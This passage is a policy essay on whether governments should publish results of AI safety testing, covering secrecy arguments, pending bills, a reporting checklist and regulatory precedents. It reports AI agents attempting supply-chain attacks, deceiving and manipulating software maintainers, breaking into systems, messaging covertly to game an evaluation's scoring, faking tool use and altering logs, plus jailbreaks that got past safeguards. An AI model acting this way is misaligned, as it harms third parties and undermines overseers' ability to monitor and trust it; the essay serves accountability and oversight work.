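| A model that solves half the tasks needs extra monitoring | Rules | Publish | Developers need to know the rule, and they cannot easily aim below the mark without the tasks |
| The developer, the exact model version and the private firm that ran the tasks | Participants | Publish | The model is on sale, so its existence is no longer a secret |
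| Two weeks with a version that did not refuse; the developer could correct errors but not block the report | Terms of access | Publish | Readers need this to interpret the score, and it reveals nothing about how the model works |
| The 40 tasks and their solutions | Methods | Withhold | The agency wants to use them again |
| 24 of 40 solved, one attempt each, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 45 to 75 per cent | Results | Publish | The score does not help anyone attack, and the interval discourages readers from treating it as exact |
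| A prompt that defeated the safeguards for 30 of 50 harmful requests | Methods and results | Redact | The prompt would help attackers; the failure rate would help customers |
| The developer's notes on the design of its filter | Methods | Withhold | They are a trade secret and could help someone get round the filter |
| A previously unknown flaw that the model found in a popular file-transfer program | Results | Delay | The program's maker gets 90 days to fix it |
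| A comparison with secret intelligence about a foreign model | Results | Withhold | It would show the rival what the agency knows, and perhaps how it found out |
| A setup mistake that gave the model internet access in two runs; the developer added monitoring and released the model | Methods and decisions | Publish | Both facts affect how readers should judge the test and the product |

Half of the entries appear in full, and customers also learn how often the jailbreak worked. They can see that the model is probably good at hacking, that its safeguards have a serious weakness, and that the developer has responded.

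Some of these marks are debatable. A failure rate of 30 in 50 might attract attackers, so an official could reasonably delay publishing it until the developer had improved the filter. But none of the five arguments justifies leaving out the setup mistake, which an agency would be tempted to omit.

Executive Order 14409 contains no instruction to mark up a report in this way. If the accounts of people who have seen the framework are right, it consists largely of rules, which are among the easiest entries to publish. The government nevertheless claimed that it could not separate out any passage of the seven-page framework for release.

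### The administration's case

No official seems to have published a full defence of this secrecy, but the press has reported two reasons for it. The first is security. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to remain secret and that some tests could contain classified information. The second is that the framework is still changing. Some of Mitchell's sources complained that officials had given companies little guidance, while others said the rules would evolve with the technology. Officials could add that if they published an early version, companies might plan around rules the government expected to replace.

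The administration can also argue that a voluntary scheme is not regulation. Regulations bind people who never agreed to them, which is the main reason American agencies usually have to publish a draft and invite comments. The order rules out mandatory licensing under the scheme, and a developer that dislikes the terms can release its model without a review. The framework would then resemble the terms of a business agreement, many of which governments keep private. There is no public evidence that officials have punished any developer for declining to take part.

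This is a good answer to people who wanted a formal comment period, but a weaker one to people who want to read the text, because FOIA requires agencies to make available the policy statements they have adopted, including non-binding ones, unless an exemption applies.

Many critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". A source familiar with the discussions told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 predate the framework and were imposed under a separate law, so they do not prove that it is compulsory, but a company deciding whether to opt out would have good reason to consider them.

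Even the companies inside the scheme have trouble consulting its terms. They had seen a draft and proposed changes, but at the August meeting the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that they were essentially relying on memory. A company that cannot reread an agreement will struggle to show that officials have not followed it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* similarly argues, of the order as a whole, that "blackbox decisions" are difficult to contest.

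According to the same Axios story, the final version contained no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. OpenAI had already admitted before the meeting that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so officials almost certainly knew about the problem.

The security argument also does not cover many of the things a test might find. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If a test showed that a model leaked its users' medical details, those users would have a strong interest in knowing, and the finding would be of little use to a foreign army.

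None of the five arguments is a reason for the government to hide its legal authority for the scheme, either. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

### Cato, McGuire and the smaller laboratories

Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that evaluations should not reveal information that would help someone mount a cyberattack. But he argues that "specific, targeted restrictions" would be enough, and that the government has no justification for hiding the criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art".

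Londoño thinks the point of an outside evaluation is trust. It gives the public a second opinion on the developer's claims, and it helps a business that uses the model work out whether a failure came from the model or from the way the business set it up. A secret evaluation can do neither, and it may lead people to suspect favouritism if the government clears a model or a grudge if it blocks one. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes the same complaint on behalf of Protect Democracy and argues that the administration's past treatment of AI companies gives people no reason to trust it blindly.

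Londoño also asks whether a developer that makes a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government allows the model's release anyway. The order does not settle this. A published account of the review would at least let a court see whether the government had tested for the defect.

He goes too far in concluding that a framework raising more questions than it answers is worse than none. The order's main purpose is to protect computer networks, and a secret test can help with that. If CAISI finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, customers are safer even if they never hear about it. But a secret test cannot give them a reason to believe that this has happened.

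Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling", and Forlini quotes his objection to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. He seems to object to the rules being voluntary as well as secret, whereas Cato's Londoño fears that the scheme will become as prescriptive as a licence. People who want more regulation and people who want less can both object to rules they are not allowed to read. Both the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations, 2026). The signatories accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework, but not its standards, requirements, structure or operational details.

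Smaller laboratories cannot tell whether the rules apply to them. A company that missed the White House briefings has to decide whether to opt in without knowing what it would be agreeing to, which Semafor called a "complicated choice". It also has less help with that decision. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the largest developers already have security teams and contacts in government, and could come to treat the framework as an industry standard that nobody else had seen.

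The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which spares the companies that release them a review and may help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that some of these companies do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". According to Mitchell, officials told the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later, so these companies may eventually come under rules that they had no chance to comment on.

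Most of this evidence comes from reporters and advocacy groups describing what smaller laboratories think. Few of these laboratories have complained under their own names, perhaps because they too want to keep good relations with the government. How much business they have lost, if any, is unknown.

### Whether developers' own disclosure is enough

Government secrecy about tests would matter much less if developers told the public everything important about their models. A government report might then only repeat, at public expense, what customers could already read in a system card.

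GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case against this. OpenAI's system card described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Only UK AISI's later report revealed how much more often Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in the institute's scenarios. Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid this. An honest developer can miss a serious fault, and a law against false statements will not help with faults the developer doesn't know about.

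UK AISI's accident in July 2026 also produced information that no developer's test had. Nolan describes how the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate the real people who maintain software there. This happened during the institute's own evaluations, so the public record would contain much less if the institute had not disclosed it.

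Developers do report bad news about themselves. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, after the testing firm Irregular misconfigured the setup. Private evaluators can also find such problems, but the Associated Press points out that developers can limit their access or stop using them. A government tester in a voluntary scheme can also lose access, but it does not depend on the developer for income, which should make it easier to publish an unwelcome result.

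It is harder to say how often government tests find something the developer missed, because most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are unpublished and the published British cases may be unusually striking. Perhaps the typical government test just confirms what the developer already reported. Customers would still benefit from knowing that, since a second tester's agreement makes the developer's account more credible.

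One unpublished American study did find new problems. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The developers could learn from the exercise because their representatives attended, but their customers never got the report.

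An agency should redact a list of 139 working attacks before publishing it. But people familiar with the study told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. The agencies declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on unnamed sources. If officials had cited security instead, nobody outside the government could have checked whether that was the real reason.

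## Proposed ways to report government tests

Redacting a test report line by line does not settle who should publish it or when. There are six basic ways to report government tests, and an agency could combine several of them.

| Design | Who would publish what | When | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency card | The agency publishes its own report on each model it tests | On the day of the model's release or soon after | Test tasks, trade secrets, details that would help attackers |
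| Government summary in the system card | The developer prints a statement written by the agency | With the system card | The agency leaves out sensitive details; the developer may point out trade secrets |
| Rules only | The agency publishes its procedures and terms of access, but no results | Before testing starts | Classified thresholds |
| Delayed release | The agency publishes its full report after a fixed period | For example, 90 days after release | Fewer, because companies have had time to repair flaws |
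| Report to legislators | The agency sends a classified report to committees and publishes a summary | Every year | The summary omits classified findings and perhaps the names of models |
| Independent auditors | A private auditor publishes its findings on a developer | After each audit | Trade secrets and security details, ideally checked by a regulator |

### How the designs would work

An agency card is the proposal closest to what UK AISI does now, although UK AISI has no fixed deadline or format. It would look much like the invented report on the 40 hacking tasks. If one agency ran the same tasks on every developer's models, customers could compare the cards, which they can rarely do with system cards. The main drawback is that the cards take staff time, and CAISI has very little of it. A deadline is important because, without one, officials could withhold a report by postponing it indefinitely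 instead of openly refusing to publish it.

A government summary inside the system card would reach readers on the day the model is released. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra came out weeks after release. But the developer would control the rest of the card, and perhaps the summary too. Anthropic had the right to edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, and an agency that depends on voluntary access might accept similar terms. The agency could protect itself by posting the same text on its own website.

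Publishing only the rules would be the easiest change to the August 2026 framework. It would address the smaller laboratories' main complaint, but customers would still learn nothing about any particular model.

Delayed release works well for a software flaw that needs fixing, but badly for a whole report. A report on GPT-6 Astra held for 90 days after the model's launch on 3 September would have come out on 2 December. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before that date, and many customers would have read the report just as they stopped using the older model.

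A classified report would let legislators question officials about results too sensitive to publish. A public summary would probably combine results from several models, as UK AISI's trends report did, so it would be more useful for making policy than for choosing a product.

Auditors usually examine a developer's own tests and procedures, so their reports would add to a government's results without replacing them. An auditor could also examine CAISI and report whether its public cards matched its internal findings. That would address the fear that political pressure might change the agency's conclusions.

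### A bill for compulsory, classified tests

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

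The bill calls for "standardized and classified" testing. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including a summary of the test outcomes, and it would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years.

The bill does not require anyone to publish the results. It mentions transparency only as a purpose of "classified, independent third-party assessments", where the word can hardly mean openness to the public. In the 40-task example, the developer would learn its score, Congress would learn the general trend, and customers would learn nothing unless somebody chose to tell them. The bill does not specify whether the yearly plan should be public. Congress often requires agencies to submit such reports in unclassified form with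 a classified annex, and adding that requirement here would make the bill match the fifth design in the table.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later they were pressing Senate leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". A longer draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a programme with the same name.

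### The Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation. It would require CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, but would not require it to publish the evaluations.

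The draft's confidentiality clause could make publication harder than it is now. Information that a developer provides to CAISI under the Act would be exempt from FOIA, and officials could make it public only with the developer's consent. Governments also could not use this information to regulate the developer's activity. The clause would clearly cover a company's notes on its safeguards, but it is less clear whether it would cover a score that CAISI measured itself, as is also the case with FOIA's Exemption 4. If a court decided that it did, every developer could veto its own agency card. The sponsors could prevent this by stating in the bill that the agency's own results are not the developer's information.

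The draft goes further on audits. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. The auditor would judge whether the developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. It would have access to unredacted records and would have to describe any material limit on that access. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI.

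The auditors would report to CAISI's director, who would publish periodic summaries of "aggregate" findings. The director could redact these to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. The director might report, for example, that two of six developers had inadequate safeguards, without naming the two. That would worry customers of all six developers but give them no reason to switch.

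According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. They could still lose their licences, for example if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But the immunity would make an injured customer less likely to obtain the audit records through a lawsuit.

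The draft would also override state laws specifically aimed at AI model development for three years. Trahan's office expects this to affect the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Illinois's law requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit, which gives the public more information than an aggregate summary would.

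Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved the bills sent to it in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could get a floor vote in December.

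WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license outside assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena describes requirements for developers to publish information about their models and report incidents. Neither account mentions a requirement for the government to publish its own tests.

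### Other bills and the push of September 2026

Several other bills would change what CAISI or another agency does. In the table, "none reported" means press accounts of a bill do not mention a duty to publish.

| Bill | Testing | Publication of government results | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory and classified | None | Sponsors seeking a Senate vote, September 2026 |
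| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI evaluations; compulsory private audits | None for evaluations; aggregate summaries for audits | Split into separate bills, summer 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory review by licensed assessors | None reported | House Energy and Commerce Committee, September 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Testing tools and voluntary standards | None reported | Introduced in the Senate, February 2026 |
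| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Voluntary, with more data from developers | None reported | Introduced in the House, August 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review before release | None reported | Referred to two House committees, November 2026 |

The Future of AI Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or redirect its work. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would require federal science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets for AI research, but its sponsors appear to have given less thought to public access to test results.

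The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let CAISI ask developers how much of their AI development happens without human review. It would also require pre-deployment evaluations to test whether a model can do AI research by itself. Developers would still take part voluntarily, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The figures on development without human review would be valuable to the public because only the developers can currently produce them.

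Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill's 30-day review by the National Security Agency, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

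If the bill passed, the public could not tell whether a new model had passed the NSA's review or the time limit for review had run out. A one-line notice of the decision would make this clear without revealing any test results. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a reasonable argument for having the NSA do the testing, but it does not justify omitting the notice.

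The attack on Hugging Face and warnings from AI company employees gave these bills new momentum in September. Ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They also asked for progress on the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. That bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set public reporting standards for developers on subjects such as training data.

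Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on their own safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it within a week. Three Democratic senators introduced another, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* described as the latest of several efforts. But House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump called the fears behind the bills a hoax.

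Most of this activity concerns what developers should tell the government or the public. Few legislators seem to have asked what the government should tell the public about its own tests, apart from those who wrote letters about CAISI's missing reports.

### STREAM, a standard for the contents

A law requiring an agency to publish a report would still have to specify its contents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

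| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the danger; a sample question and response |
| Construction and scoring (9) | The number of questions; their type and scoring; how the testers made and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. For automated graders: the model used, the process and any comparison with other graders |
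| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to bring out the model's full ability |
| Performance (3) | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored and how the testers got their best effort. Otherwise: why there was none, and another point of comparison |
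| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would prove it wrong; predictions for the near future; the time allowed to interpret results before release; notable disagreements |

Some of the standard's criteria are alternatives to each other, so a test that uses one kind of grader and a human baseline has to meet 23 of them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for chemistry and biology but think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

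The criterion on ruling a danger in or out would change how people read the result of the 40 hacking tasks. A model whose true success rate was exactly the developer's threshold of half would solve 14 or fewer tasks about 4 per cent of the time, and 26 or more equally often. A careful tester might therefore announce beforehand that 14 or fewer would rule out the danger, 26 or more would rule it in, and anything between would be inconclusive. The model's score of 24 would then be inconclusive. The developer might still add monitoring as a precaution, but nobody could honestly say the test had proved that the model was above the threshold.

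The most useful idea for governments is STREAM's treatment of sensitive details, which a developer may leave out of the public report if it shows them to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party. The statement resembles a government summary in a system card but is narrower, since the institute might confirm only that the secret questions were difficult and the grading was fair. This approach may not require giving institutes much new access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes.

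An agency could also apply the checklist to its own card. If it withheld an answer, readers would at least see which one was missing.

STREAM measures how well a report describes a test, so a clear account of a poor test could score highly. It also has no criterion for disclosing who could edit the report or block its publication. An agency using STREAM should add one, because readers need to know whether the developer approved the text.

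### Crash-test ratings

American regulators have published safety findings on commercial products for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for example, has run its car rating programme since the late 1970s. It buys new cars from dealers, has laboratories crash them under published conditions, and gives each model up to five stars. Manufacturers must print the ratings on the price labels of new cars, which also show when the government has not rated a model. According to ABC News, the agency also uses its research to set national safety standards.

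NHTSA buys the cars it tests, which protects its independence because no manufacturer can refuse to supply a car or demand to approve the report. CAISI could do the same by paying for ordinary access to released models. It could also copy NHTSA's label by publishing a list that marks each major model as tested or untested.

The comparison fails in three ways. NHTSA tests cars that are already on sale, while much of the value of AI testing comes from finding a danger before release. CAISI cannot buy a closed model with its safeguards removed, so it would need the developer's cooperation for its most informative tests. NHTSA can publish the dimensions of its concrete barrier and keep using it for years, while a hacking task is no longer useful once models have learned the solution.

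### Drug reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes much longer documents. A 2007 law requires it to post its review file for a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approval. The file includes a summary that covers the reviewers' conclusions, any important disagreements between them, and how the agency resolved them. The FDA must publish the summary within 48 hours of approval unless it needs redacting. The agency removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before posting the documents.

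Under one clause of that law, a scientific review counts as the reviewer's work, and managers may not alter it once it is final. A manager who disagrees must write a separate explanation. If CAISI had such a rule, the White House could still overrule its testers but not rewrite their findings.

A drug company has to submit its evidence to the FDA and accept publication because it needs the agency's approval to sell its product, whereas a developer can avoid CAISI altogether. The FDA's publication deadline runs from its own approval. CAISI does not approve models, so its deadline would have to run from the developer's release. The FDA mostly reviews trials that companies run themselves, so its published files are more like expert commentary on a system card than a report of a government test. An approved drug also keeps the same formula, while a developer can change a model's safeguards the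 week after release.

For many years the FDA's publication rules had a serious gap. They covered approvals, but the agency kept most of its rejection letters private until 2025, when it began publishing large numbers of them. An AI agency could create the same gap if it reported on models that reached the market but not on those a developer withdrew after a bad test.

### The charter for software flaws

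When an American agency discovers an unknown flaw in a piece of software, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for spying and hacking. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. The National Security Agency runs the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies of a new flaw. Those agencies have five business days to object to the proposed decision. If they cannot agree, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies decides. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

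The charter lists the questions officials must consider, such as how many people use the software and how likely criminals are to find the flaw. It also calls for an annual report with at least an unclassified summary. One such report gave the number of flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023 (39) but not the number kept secret.

The White House has published its rules for handling unrepaired security flaws without revealing the flaws themselves, even though few government secrets are more useful to an attacker. This is the best precedent for publishing the August 2026 framework. The NSA already follows a public charter in that process, so it could probably follow one when deciding which AI models the framework covers.

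The charter is a weaker precedent for publishing results. Its main purpose is to get flaws repaired, so the agencies normally tell the manufacturer, not the public. It also lets an agreement with a private partner limit disclosure, and a nondisclosure clause in an AI testing agreement could create the same exception. Outsiders see so few of the decisions that they cannot easily check whether officials follow the charter.

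### Who controls what private testers publish

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 hires its own outside auditor. The company will normally control publication through its contract with the auditor, unless the government or the auditor insists on other terms. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

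According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force will put the accord into practice and may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could operate openly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund, publishes disciplinary actions against its own members. But a federal regulator approves its rules under powers granted by Congress. An AI body created under a voluntary accord would have no comparable supervisor, so its members could decide how much the public learned.

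California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public registry of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about misconduct. Customers could check whether an auditor existed and what it claimed to be able to do. The registry would not publish audit findings, and access to them would still depend on contracts and other laws.

Evaluators embedded in a company could see much more than an auditor who visits twice a year, because they could follow a model through training and find out about tests the company abandoned. The ten business days METR had with Opus 5.5 were too short for that. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

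Evaluators with better access learn more of a company's secrets, so the company will want more control over what they write. METR's arrangement for Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, which let it read the unredacted text and publish its own opinion, suggests a workable compromise. Embedded evaluators would mainly be useful to the company if they needed approval for every sentence, but with METR's rights they could tell the public whether the redactions hid anything important.

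METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much a private tester can reveal when it publishes under its own name. On 26 August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI and the research group Redwood published their own reports the same day.

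Three weeks later, the letter from the ten House members relied on an independent review with the same date. According to ExecutiveGov, the members cited the review's findings that the agents had faked the use of software tools and manipulated log files. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for about a week. Legislators could use these details because they were public. No published CAISI report on an American model in 2026 contained similar details.

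METR controlled its own conclusions, but it needed records held by OpenAI to investigate the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI had then admitted responsibility, so OpenAI had little left to hide and much to gain from an outside account. If the victim of an attack had not noticed it, the developer could decline to invite outside investigators, and no American law would give METR or CAISI a right to the records.
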